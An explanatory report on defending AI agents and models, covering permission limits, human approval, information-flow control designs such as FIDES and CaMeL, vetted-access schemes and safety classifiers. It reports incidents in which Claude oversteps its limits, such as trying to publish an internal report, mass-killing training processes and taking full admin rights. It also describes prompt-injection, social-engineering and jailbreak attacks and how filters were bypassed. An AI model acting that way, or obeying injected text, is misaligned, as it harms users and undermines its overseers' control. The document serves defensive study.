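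Anthropic describes three more cases from its own offices in which an automated check stopped what Claude was trying to do. After a report failed to upload to an internal drive, Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. In a long session, it tried to shut down processes across about two thousand containers and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of graphics processors. When asked to set up read-only access to billing, it chose a role with full administrative control.

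Anthropic does not give a rate for such incidents, so they show that agents overstep without being attacked, but not how often. They are also a good argument for least privilege, because in all three cases the agent's permissions were apparently wider than its task required, and narrower ones would have stopped it without anyone having to judge the action.

### Approval by people

When a developer cannot decide in advance whether an action is acceptable, the application can stop and ask the user. Claude Code users approve 97% of these requests. Most of the requests are probably safe, so the high approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they evidently pay more attention to some questions than to others.

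An experiment by Anthropic gives more direct evidence. The company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

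The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing approval requests with the classifier. But even if real users were three times as careful as the testers, they would still approve most of the dangerous commands. The classifier, which is a type of filter, also misses some attacks. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

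*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as a limited budget. It compares a guard that sends a person five actions a day with one that sends five hundred, and argues that the second gives more oversight but a worse outcome. Its results come from modelling, but the testers' decline over a session is consistent with them. Sandboxes reduce the load on reviewers because actions inside the boundary need no approval. In Anthropic's internal use, sandboxing cut approval requests by 84%.

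### Labels on data

Information-flow control can settle many of these questions by calculation. Unlike an allowlist, which treats every call to "send message" alike, it bases the decision on where the data behind the call came from.

Suppose Ana asks an email assistant to compare the prices on a supplier's web page with a private budget file and email a summary to her colleague Ben. The system first gives each item two labels, one for whether it is trusted and one for who may read it. The second is more precise than marking the item "public" or "private".

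| Item | Trusted? | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's request | Yes | Anyone |
| Supplier's web page | No | Anyone |
| Budget file | Yes | Ana and Ben |
| Anything the model writes after reading all three | No | Ana and Ben |

The last row comes from a rule for carrying labels forward. If the model produces z from x and y, then:

**trusted(z) = trusted(x) and trusted(y)**

**readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)**

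The symbol ∩ means the people who appear in both sets. The system can't determine exactly which parts of the conversation influenced the model's output, so it treats all of them as having influenced it.

Before each tool call, the system checks the labels against a policy. Costa and colleagues give two basic rules. The trusted-action rule allows a call with real consequences only if everything that led to it is trusted. The permitted-flow rule allows data to go only to people allowed to read it.

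Now suppose the web page contains hidden text telling the assistant to email the budget to an outsider, and the model obeys. The email call breaks the trusted-action rule because the web page is untrusted, and it breaks the permitted-flow rule because the outsider isn't allowed to read the file. The system blocks the call without needing to recognise the hidden text as an attack.

The honest email to Ben also breaks the trusted-action rule, because the model has read the same web page, but it satisfies the permitted-flow rule, because Ben may read the budget. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) lets a tool that sends out data run if the call satisfies either rule, so Ben would get his email. The web page could still distort what the email said. A bank transfer has to satisfy the trusted-action rule, so the assistant could not make one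 after reading the page unless a person approved it.

### FIDES and CaMeL

With labels alone, one untrusted page blocks most of what an agent might do afterwards. Costa and colleagues at Microsoft designed FIDES to reduce this problem. FIDES stores untrusted text in a variable, and the main model receives only the variable's name. The model can then direct the application to send the contents to Ben without processing them itself, so its decision to send them remains trusted. If the text needs summarising, a second, quarantined model with no access to tools summarises it, and its answer goes into another variable.

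Sometimes the main model's next step depends on what the text says. The main model can then request a restricted answer from the quarantined model, such as "yes" or "no" to whether an email contains a meeting request. A yes-or-no answer is one bit, which is too small to contain an attacker's instructions, so a policy may reasonably let the agent act on it. The main model can also read a variable in full, but the conversation then becomes untrusted.

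Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with OpenAI's GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks and 36 attackers' goals in four simulated settings. After they removed cases that the benchmark had scored incorrectly, they counted 152 successful injections against an agent with no defence. FIDES let through 21 with its policy checks switched off and none with them on. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack.

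| Setting | No defence | Labels and policy checks only | FIDES with policy checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack (workplace messaging) | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

The average completion rate across the four settings fell from 84% with no defence to 50% with FIDES. Most of the failures were intended. For instance, many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy forbids. Other failures happened because GPT-4o confused variable names or made unnecessary calls. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, the agent completed 68% of the travel tasks under FIDES, compared with 41% with GPT-4o.

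CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented in 2025, separates the two models more strictly. A privileged model receives only the user's request and writes the whole plan as a short program before the agent reads anything else. A quarantined model extracts information from untrusted text. An interpreter runs the program, carries the labels forward and checks the policy at each call. An injected instruction therefore can't add a step to the plan. However, CaMeL can't handle a request such as "do everything on my to-do list", because the steps depend on text that the privileged model is not given.

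Tallam and Miller report that CaMeL originally completed 67% of AgentDojo tasks. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested it independently with attacks that a language model rewrote over six rounds, based only on which attempts had succeeded. Against CaMeL, these attacks succeeded in 0 to 1.8% of cases across five models. A purpose-built text filter blocked all the benchmark's standard attacks on GPT-4o-mini but let through 28% of the rewritten ones. However, CaMeL also reduced the share of tasks completed when there was no attack, from 70.2% to 40.4% with Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 63.2% to 28.1% with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

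Both designs also use extra computation, which Costa and colleagues did not measure for FIDES. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements for both designs, adapted to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. CaMeL used 1.88 times as many tokens as an undefended agent, and FIDES used 29.6 times as many. FIDES used more because it sends the full history back to the planner at every step, while CaMeL plans once. The ratios may well be different for office tasks.

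### Designs from 2026

Kolluri and colleagues argue that earlier comparisons exaggerate how much these defences reduce an agent's usefulness. Those tests gave the defended agent no human help, but compared it with an undefended agent that in real use would stop for approval before every consequential action. The researchers therefore counted the tasks each agent could complete without any approvals. By this measure, information-flow control makes an agent more useful. With OpenAI's o3-mini, an ordinary agent that asks before each consequential action completed 24.3% of tasks without approval, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 59.1% for their own design, PRUDENTIA.

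PRUDENTIA builds on FIDES by showing the model the labels and policies so that it can plan around them. It can also prompt a person to endorse a piece of text, which changes the label from untrusted to trusted. If an email lists ten jobs, one endorsement replaces ten separate approvals. With o4-mini, PRUDENTIA needed about half as many approvals as FIDES but completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% against 75.7%).

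Their calculations assume that the person would refuse any action caused by an attack. Anthropic's testers refused such actions far too rarely for that assumption to be safe. Endorsement makes a mistake more serious, because a person who endorses a malicious email without reading it removes the protection from all ten jobs at once. But a person who is asked one question instead of ten may be more likely to read it.

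Two papers from 2026 extend CaMeL, whose policies each examine one call at a time. *CaMeLoT* adds temporal logic, a notation for rules about the order of events, such as a ban on sending messages outside the company after opening a payroll file. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* applies the design to groups of agents. This required documenting the format of every tool's output, because the planner writes its program before seeing any results. The paper describes this as a modest, one-time job.

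Agents that operate a screen are harder to protect. A call to "send message" has a clear meaning, but a click can log in, delete a file or open a malicious site, depending on what is under the pointer. Foerster and colleagues therefore left out the data policies and relied on a fixed plan with many branches. Injected text could not add an action, but a deceptive page could still steer the agent down the wrong branch, and the extra checks they tried did not reliably prevent this. The design kept at most 57% of a leading model's performance when a task counted as solved if any of five attempts succeeded, and it kept 28% on the first attempt alone.

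### What the guarantee covers

Information-flow control guarantees that text from an untrusted source cannot cause a tool call that the policy forbids. This holds however persuasive the text is and however easily the model is misled, because ordinary software decides whether to allow each call. The guarantee assumes that every item carries the right label, that the policy forbids every harmful flow, and that the tools and the enforcement software work correctly. Kolluri and colleagues also assume that the user and the planning model are trustworthy.

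The first assumption was easy to meet in the FIDES test, because Costa and colleagues labelled as untrusted every data field that at least one of the benchmark's attacks targeted. A company would have to label its data without knowing where attacks will come from. The result of zero successful injections therefore shows what the method achieves when the labels are right, but it is little evidence of how often they will be right in practice.

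For private data, the formal property is called explicit secrecy. Let g be the combined effect of a sequence of tool calls on stored data, and let d₁ and d₂ be two versions of that data that differ only in their secret parts. Explicit secrecy requires that g(d₁) and g(d₂) also have the same public parts. An outsider who sees only the public data then can't learn a secret from what the calls write there. The outsider may still learn something from which calls the agent makes. If an assistant books a lawyer only when a private file mentions a merger, the booking reveals the merger. Costa and colleagues accept this gap because closing it would essentially mean banning publicly visible actions after the agent has read anything private. The guarantee also doesn't cover information that the timing of actions can leak.

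It also doesn't cover a model's own errors. In the earlier example, Claude tried to publish an internal report after an upload failed. If the conversation contained only trusted material, publishing the report would satisfy the trusted-action rule, so a policy that requires an action to satisfy only one of the two rules would allow it. A policy that requires both would block it, because the public isn't allowed to read an internal report, but that policy would also block many messages that users want to send.

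The assumption that the user is trustworthy can fail even when the user means well. In a February 2026 exercise at Anthropic, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a malicious request that looked like routine work. The agent sent out secret access keys in 24 of 25 repetitions. The request was labeled as trusted because it came from the user. Anthropic concluded that only limits on files and network connections would have stopped the attack, because they apply no matter who gives the instruction.

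When the user is the attacker, tool limits restrict only what the agent can do directly. A sandbox can stop an agent from attacking a bank's live system, but if the model describes a flaw in its answer, the user can exploit that flaw outside the sandbox. Like compute caps, tool limits also don't constrain anyone who runs a downloaded copy of an open-weight model.

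## Can a capability be kept for vetted users?

When the attacker may be the user, a developer can check who people are before giving them a capability. This works only if they never receive a copy of the model. Instead, the model stays on the developer's servers, and people use it through an interface the developer controls, usually over the internet. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) gave this arrangement its name.

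Shevlane starts from the fact that a trained model is both information and a tool, because people can copy and share its weights and, with the right computer, run them. A developer that publishes only part of this information has no good way to allow some uses and prevent others. Microsoft researchers tried partial release with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose output was often offensive, by leaving out the last piece of code needed to produce text. The chatbot produced nothing without that code, but users who found a substitute online had full use of it. With an online service, the developer can make people log in, monitor what they do and withdraw a function that turns out to be dangerous.

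Structured access needs two sets of controls. Use controls govern who may use the system and for what. They can be procedural. For example, a developer that doesn't want its model used for medical diagnosis could turn away anyone who plans to use it that way, instead of removing medical text from the training data. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from retraining or rebuilding the model without those limits. Ordinary users therefore have only black-box access, although Shevlane suggests developers could let academics run tests on a model's internals without handing over the weights.

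GPT-3 was an early example. OpenAI approved each user and application, partly for commercial reasons and partly because it feared mass-produced disinformation. The trusted access schemes of 2026 are narrower. The general public can use most current models, and vetting mainly affects how much help a user gets with cybersecurity or biology.

### OpenAI's levels of access

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced the company's cybersecurity scheme in February. By May the scheme had three levels of access, and OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how each responded when a user asked for a working demonstration of a published software flaw, to check that a repair had worked. With ordinary access, the system flagged the request or offered safer help, such as a program that checks for affected versions. A vetted user got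 the demonstration and a vulnerable test program to run it on, but the model would not run it against a live system. Only GPT-5.5-Cyber, a variant for a smaller group of defenders, would do that.

In August, OpenAI rearranged the levels as Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) explains that GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's general model at the time, was restricted both by filters around the model and by its own tendency to refuse. Blue removed the filters for cybersecurity work but left the model's tendency to refuse in place. For Red, OpenAI trained a separate version, GPT-5.6-Cyber, to refuse less often.

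OpenAI tested both levels on advanced requests, such as combining several exploits into one attack. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with ordinary access and 2.0% with Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%. Removing the filters changed almost nothing because the model itself still refused nearly all of these requests. The test did not include ordinary defensive work, where Blue may well make more difference.

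Anthropic loosens the safeguards on one shared model for vetted users, which requires no further training and can be done one account at a time. Training a separate version gives the developer a second set of weights to protect from theft.

The level a user needs also depends on the model. The table gives OpenAI's rules as they stood at the end of November 2026.

| Model | No approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
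|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the user's organisation has Red approval | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
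| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, with separate approval |

The newest general models thus require the higher level. In May, most vetted defenders could use OpenAI's strongest general model with fewer refusals, but Blue does not give them fewer refusals on GPT-6.2 Astra. In August, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that OpenAI was also delaying the first Astra model because it had reached critical hacking abilities in safety testing. The exception in the second row is recent. In mid-November, OpenAI still gave only Red customers fewer refusals on GPT-6 Astra and was working on extending this to Blue.

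Individuals applying for Blue must be at least 18, have an eligible paid plan, pass an identity check and register a physical security key, a small device used to sign in. They can then no longer sign in with a password or a code sent by email or text message. Only organisations can apply for Red. Customers at both levels may work only on systems they own or have permission to test, and may not pass their access on to their own customers. Buying a contract doesn't guarantee approval.

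### Anthropic's programs

Anthropic began by choosing partners itself. In April 2026 it launched Project Glasswing, in which about 50 organisations used Claude Mythos Preview to find flaws in software. *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners* (Tolomia, 2026) describes the project's growth in June. When Anthropic announced the expansion, it wrote that it did not yet have safeguards strong enough to release such a model generally, and that to its knowledge no other developer did either. It released Fable 5 to the public on June 9, with new classifiers.

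The limit on what the public can do has since changed. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, from September, allows ordinary users to search for software flaws but not to develop exploits for them. Developing exploits is still reserved for vetted users, who have been able to apply for three levels of access since October. The table summarises the rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
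|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Investigating break-ins, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws | Authorised test attacks, exploit development | Authorised test attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit for organisations | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

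Individuals prove their identity with a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. A company that wants Red Team Access for its own staff must document its security program, name the leader of its testing team and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. It must also show evidence of skill, such as professional certifications or published research. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation can qualify if it has been in business for a year, has two certified testers and can document recent work.

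Account security also becomes stricter with each level. Organisations with Defense Access must use a second sign-in step and replace their access keys at least every seven days. From December 15, 2026, they must use a phishing-resistant sign-in method and can no longer use long-lived keys. Red Team Access already requires background checks, company-controlled devices and limits on outgoing network traffic. Anthropic bans some activities at every level, including extortion and the mass destruction of data.

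A security firm needs separate approval to use this access for clients. Under the usual arrangement, the firm's staff run the model and check the results, and the client never writes a prompt or reads the raw output. This applies structured access a second time, since the client benefits from the model but can't use it directly. Anthropic doesn't yet accept products that let a firm's customers prompt the model.

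Users approved for cybersecurity work are still subject to the biology safeguards. Anthropic developed the Life Sciences Verification Program for biologists with the US government. Anthropic had enrolled the first participants by late August, while other researchers in biology and chemistry remained limited to its less capable Opus models. Life scientists can now apply for access to the current version, Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. OpenAI has a similar scheme for selected life-science institutions that already have service agreements with it, and considers their biosafety and security controls as well as the intended use.

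Some researchers have proposed a finer division, in which the developer sorts answers into categories and requires a verified credential for each. A hospital toxicologist could then get detailed answers about poisons but no help with exploits. The system would no longer have to guess a user's intentions from the wording of a question. Filters would still have to sort answers correctly, though, and there would be many more credentials to check. Anthropic's reviews for Red Team Access already take longer than the two-week target because of high demand. A professional certificate also shows that its holder is competent, but not that they are honest.

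### The export controls of June 2026

On Friday, June 12, three days after the release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government placed export controls on both models. The order required Anthropic to deny access to foreign nationals inside and outside the United States. Because the order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, the company shut off both models for everyone.

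Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) attributes the order to a report by researchers at Amazon. The researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, for one of them, to write code showing how to exploit it. Anthropic replied that this was routine defensive work. In its own tests, less capable models such as Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 identified the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tried could reproduce the exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025.

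If those tests are right, the controls did little to keep that particular help from attackers, who could get it from other models. But the tests don't fully answer the government's apparent concern. A bypass that produces something harmless is still evidence of a gap in the safeguard, and only further testing can show whether the gap extends to anything worse.

Over the next two weeks, Anthropic trained a classifier that, by its own figures, blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Anthropic reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce, tested both the old and new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong. On June 26, the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls by June 30,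 and Fable 5 returned the next day.

The shutdown also affected the vetted partners using Mythos 5. Anthropic had approved them as organisations, so it presumably had no record of each employee's nationality. A vetting scheme can only enforce rules about facts it checks. Even the current program for individuals accepts a driver's licence, which in many countries doesn't prove citizenship.

Structured access let Anthropic withdraw both models within days of releasing them. But the company had no way to carry out the narrower order, so defenders lost access along with everyone else.

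### Government review before release

Developers and governments had no agreed way to judge how serious a bypass was. Anthropic began drafting a scoring system with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It would score a bypass on how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little work it takes to use and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account of its tests, the Amazon technique would score low on the first measure.

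Anthropic also promised US agencies earlier access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security. The agencies could test the models and their safeguards before broad release, with help from Anthropic's staff. These are Anthropic's own commitments, and the company also called for regulation that would apply equally to all leading developers. In the same month, a presidential memo ordered a partnership between AI companies and national security agencies, to be set up by October. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* reported that the partnership's tasks would include joint testing of AI systems.

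Anthropic also reviews every application for Specialized Access with the US government. Shevlane considered the objection that structured access concentrates power in the companies that own the models, and answered that governments could regulate access or companies could hand the decisions to others. Involving the US government takes some of this power from the companies but gives it to one country. Glasswing's June expansion covered organisations in more than fifteen countries, but in September Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations while Anthropic discussed wider access with the government.

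### Misuse, stolen accounts and rejected applicants

OpenAI wrote in May that broader access would require more confidence in who is using the model, which systems they are targeting and whether they have authorisation. An identity check addresses only who the user is. For targets and authorisation, developers rely heavily on applicants' statements and on monitoring.

Both companies monitor their vetted users, which requires records such as the 30 days of traffic that Anthropic keeps. Some businesses object to a supplier storing their data, so Anthropic is introducing a system that keeps the records on the customer's own infrastructure. Automated checks still run on the records, but by default the customer does any human review. That should work reasonably well against a dishonest employee, but it is much weaker if the organisation's managers are behind the misuse.

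Stolen accounts become a larger problem as a scheme grows. If each of n accounts has an independent probability q of falling into an attacker's hands during a year, the probability that at least one does is:

**P = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ**

With an invented q of 0.1%, P is about 18% for 200 accounts and 63% for 1,000. If 200 organisations with Red Team Access had 75 users each, there would be 15,000 users. With that many users, account security and quick detection matter at least as much as the initial vetting, which helps explain the physical keys and the frequent replacement of access keys. A thief who gets into an account can use it only until the developer notices and shuts it off.

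Anthropic says that companies trying to copy its models often use thousands of fake accounts. That is a good reason to check identities, but it doesn't show how many impostors would pass the checks.

Vetting can also exclude people with legitimate work to do. Axios reported in August that many defenders were facing high refusal rates across the leading models. Independent researchers who develop exploits to report flaws can't apply for Red Team Access or Daybreak Red, however experienced they are. Applicants Anthropic rejects can try again after seven days with stronger evidence, which helps people rejected by mistake but also gives impostors another attempt.

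Both companies explain their rules at length, but their explanations include no figures for misuse by approved users, stolen accounts or legitimate applicants turned away. The rate of wrongful rejection would be hard to calculate because the developer would have to find out which rejected applicants were legitimate. The companies could more easily publish the numbers of applications, approvals and suspensions, which would at least show how selective the schemes are.

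There is more evidence of benefit. By the time of the June expansion, Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that Anthropic rated high or critical in severity. Vetted users therefore did a great deal of defensive work with the model, though the count doesn't show how many of those flaws they could have found with a publicly available model, or how many they had fixed.

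## How well do filters on requests and answers work?

For users outside the vetted schemes, developers rely mainly on two barriers. They train the model to refuse harmful requests, and they use a separate safety classifier to check the text that goes into and comes out of the model.

In the simplest form of refusal training, the developer shows the model harmful requests paired with refusals and adjusts the weights until it refuses similar requests. Developers also train on preferences. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the developer trains the language model towards answers that the second model scores highly. Siddiqui and colleagues point out that both methods rely on the model to generalise from examples. A model that generalises too broadly refuses harmless requests, and the training may not carry over to situations the examples didn't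 cover.

Refusal training works well when nobody is trying to get around it, but much less well against jailbreaks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports that Mythos 5, without any filters, gave a harmless response to 97.1% of harmful single requests and refused only 0.03% of harmless ones, across 16 policy areas and seven languages. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) ran thousands of automated jailbreak attempts against an older Claude model that had only refusal training, and it blocked 14% of them. The two tests used different models and subjects, and the second kept only attempts that had worked on a model without refusal training. Even so, we would expect such a gap if refusal training changes what a model usually does much more than what someone can get it to do.

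A separate classifier performs only one task, and the developer can retrain it without changing the model. An attacker then has to find wording that gets past both the model and the classifier. But the classifier isn't always responsible for most of the refusals. When OpenAI removed the cybersecurity filters for its Daybreak Blue users, the model still refused nearly all of the advanced requests.

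### From written rules to a classifier

Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic based their classifier on a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules that sort content into harmful and harmless categories. For chemical weapons, the harmful categories include acquiring restricted chemicals and scaling up their production, while the harmless ones include common medications and school chemistry. Without the harmless list, the classifier would block far too much harmless content.

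A language model with no refusal training then writes requests for every category, with harmful and harmless answers to each. The developers create more examples by translating and rewording these and adding known types of jailbreak. They also use another model to invent new attacks. They mix in ordinary harmless text and train a language model to label the whole collection. If a new threat appears, they can edit the rules and run the process again, without finding real examples of people planning chemical attacks.

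Requests and answers get separate classifiers. The request classifier reads the whole input. The answer classifier runs while the model is writing and, after each token, estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. The system stops the answer at the first position k where:

**p(harmful | t₁, …, tₖ) > τ**

Here t₁ to tₖ are the tokens written so far, and τ is the threshold. Training penalises the classifier at every position where its prediction differs from the label of the finished answer. This teaches it to flag harmful answers early, before the user sees text that the system can't take back. The answer classifier can miss disguised answers, so the request classifier blocks requests designed to produce them. Both classifiers read only text, so they work under black-box conditions.

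### What the first tests found

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack an early version, and about 183 actively participated. They had ten questions on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear subjects, and could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues estimate the total effort at 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail of an unrestricted model's answers. When the researchers required detail similar to the unrestricted model's, no participant got answers to more than six questions, even across all their reports.

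One report first looked like a complete success, but the classifier had worked and flagged the answer. A software error in the surrounding system had then let through up to 128 more tokens.

This early version also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, too much for a usable product. The researchers then built a second system to guard against chemical weapons, with smaller classifiers, a longer list of harmless content and new thresholds. It blocked more than 95% of 5,681 automated jailbreak attempts of types absent from its training. It refused only 0.38 percentage points more of ordinary conversations than the model did alone, and it added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model. However, the people who spent thousands of hours testing the early version never attacked this second system, so their results are evidence only for the version that was too strict to use.

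The researchers partly closed this gap by replaying a sample of the human attackers' prompts. 14% succeeded against refusal training alone, 2% when a request classifier was added, and 0.5% with both classifiers. Only 16% succeeded against a model with no refusal training, because the attackers had distorted many questions to get past the classifiers. An improved version did better still while wrongly refusing about 1.7% of traffic. But the attackers had written their prompts to beat a different system, and they would presumably have adapted to this one.

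By the time of Fable 5, Anthropic had moved to a two-stage design for cybersecurity. A probe screens all traffic by reading the model's activations and passes anything suspicious to a language-model classifier. Whether the traffic is blocked depends on both results. Anthropic trained this classifier on harmful exchanges, varied to imitate likely jailbreaks, and on attacks generated by automated attackers. It gave extra weight to long agent tasks, which the earlier tests with ten fixed questions had not covered.

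### Rare harmful requests

Suppose a service receives a million requests, of which 10 are harmful. Its filter catches 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. On average, it stops 9.9 harmful requests and blocks about 10,000 harmless ones. In general, let p be the share of requests that are harmful, t the share of those that the filter catches and f the false-positive rate. The share of blocked requests that really are harmful is then:

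**p × t / (p × t + (1 − p) × f)**

In this example, only about 1 in 1,000 blocked requests is harmful. The filter is quite accurate, but harmful requests are so rare that even a low false-positive rate makes it block far more harmless requests than harmful ones.

A classifier scores each request, and the developer tunes it by setting the threshold, the score at which blocking starts. The table shows how changing the threshold might shift the balance between missed attacks and false alarms for the same million requests. All the rates are invented.

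| Threshold | Harmful requests caught | False-positive rate | Harmful requests stopped, of 10 | Harmless requests blocked | Harmless blocked per harmful stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 99.9% | 5% | 9.99 | 50,000 | 5,005 |
| Low | 99% | 1% | 9.9 | 10,000 | 1,010 |
| Medium | 90% | 0.1% | 9 | 1,000 | 111 |
| High | 70% | 0.01% | 7 | 100 | 14 |

The best row depends on how much harm one missed request could do. Blocking 40,000 more people to catch another 0.09 of a harmful request looks absurd for most subjects but might be defensible for a biological weapon. In practice, developers often decide first how many false positives they will accept. Sharma and colleagues chose the thresholds that caught the most jailbreak attempts while raising the false positive rate on a set of everyday multi-turn conversations by no more than half a percentage point.

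A developer needs a better classifier or clearer rules to reduce both kinds of error. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes work on both after Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked. Over the following weeks, Anthropic consulted experts, rewrote the rules to spell out which harmless uses were exempt, and retrained the classifier. These changes cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. Part of the drop came from Anthropic's decision to allow more topics, such as lab results and symptoms. Virology, toxicology and molecular design remained blocked.

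The example also assumes that an attacker tries only once. If someone rewords a request 100 times and each version has an independent 1% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Real attempts are not independent, and a developer that watches for repeated blocks from one account can do better than this figure suggests.

### The safety margin

A cybersecurity filter can't block the whole subject, because much of the work is defensive. In July, Anthropic published the four categories that Fable 5's classifiers were trained to distinguish.

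| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Developing exploits, authorised test attacks | Block until there are better checks on who is asking |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction |
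| Benign | Debugging, installing security updates, analysing logs | Allow |

Anthropic calls the blocked requests in the last two rows the safety margin. The company deliberately sets the threshold so low that the classifier also blocks requests that are probably harmless. An attacker who finds wording that makes a request look slightly safer than it is may get it past the filter, but will probably gain only something in the margin, not the dangerous help further from the threshold. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

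The margin makes it harder to agree on whether someone has broken the filter. SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic disputed a claimed jailbreak within days of the launch, and at the end of June the company considered all the bypasses reported so far to be minor ones within the margin. That may well be right, but it depends on the company's own judgment of which requests are harmless enough to count as margin.

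In September, Anthropic changed one of these limits. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 explains that the model may search for flaws in source code but not in compiled programs, the form that computers run. Defenders usually have the source code of their own software, whereas attackers often don't. Fable 5.1's filters still triggered more readily than those of Opus 5, a less capable model.

### What the fallback model can do

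Because Opus 4.8 answers the requests that Fable 5's filter blocks, an attacker also gets an answer, or at least whatever Opus 4.8 will provide. The protection therefore depends on both the filter and the weaker model. If the filter catches a share c of attempts, the strong model succeeds at a rate S and the fallback model at a rate W, the whole system succeeds at a rate of:

**(1 − c) × S + c × W**

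Anthropic published scores for both models on several cyber tests. The last column of this table assumes a filter that catches 99% of attempts at the start.

| Test | Mythos 5, no filter | Opus 4.8 | Filtered system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning known browser crashes into working exploits | 88.4% | 8.8% | 9.6% |
| Reproducing a known flaw from a description | 83.8% | 78.1% | 78.2% |

The same filter removes almost nine-tenths of the capability in one test and less than a tenth in the other, because Opus 4.8 is nearly as good as Mythos 5 at reproducing known flaws. In real use, Opus 4.8 has its own refusals and filters, which should lower these figures. But the filter doesn't always trigger at the start. In a separate test of exploit writing, it flagged 407 of 410 runs, but only after an average of 27 turns, so Fable 5 would have done some of the work before the switch. Anthropic still found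 Fable 5's overall performance on cyber tasks nearly identical to that of Opus 4.8.

When a developer upgrades its fallback model, blocked attackers get a more capable model too. Opus 5 wrote working exploits in 52.4% of attempts on the same browser test. With Opus 5 as the fallback, the filtered system's success rate would rise from 9.6% to about 53%. This may be why Anthropic kept Opus 4.8 as the cyber fallback for Fable 5.1 even though Opus 5 was already available. Biology requests, however, had fallen back to Opus 5 since at least August.

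### Attacks on Fable's filters

Anthropic expects its filters to hold for several days under continuous attack by top experts, but does not claim that they are unbeatable. It wants any remaining bypass to take enough time and effort that the company notices it before anyone uses it widely.

In Anthropic's own test, an automated attacker built on a version of Opus 4.7 without refusal training tried to get a target model to complete short cyber tasks. The attacker had up to 400 turns and could go back and try again whenever the target blocked it. It completed 73% of the tasks when the target was Opus 4.7, 57% when it was Opus 4.8 and 5% when it was Fable 5. Many of the tasks were simple, so Anthropic doesn't consider the 5% a serious weakness. On a revised set of tasks, Fable 5.1 was about as robust as Fable 5.

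Outside testers attacked the filters too. The table gives the main results from the system cards for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

| Tester | Target | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts over some 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak; two that worked on a single task |
| Private bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
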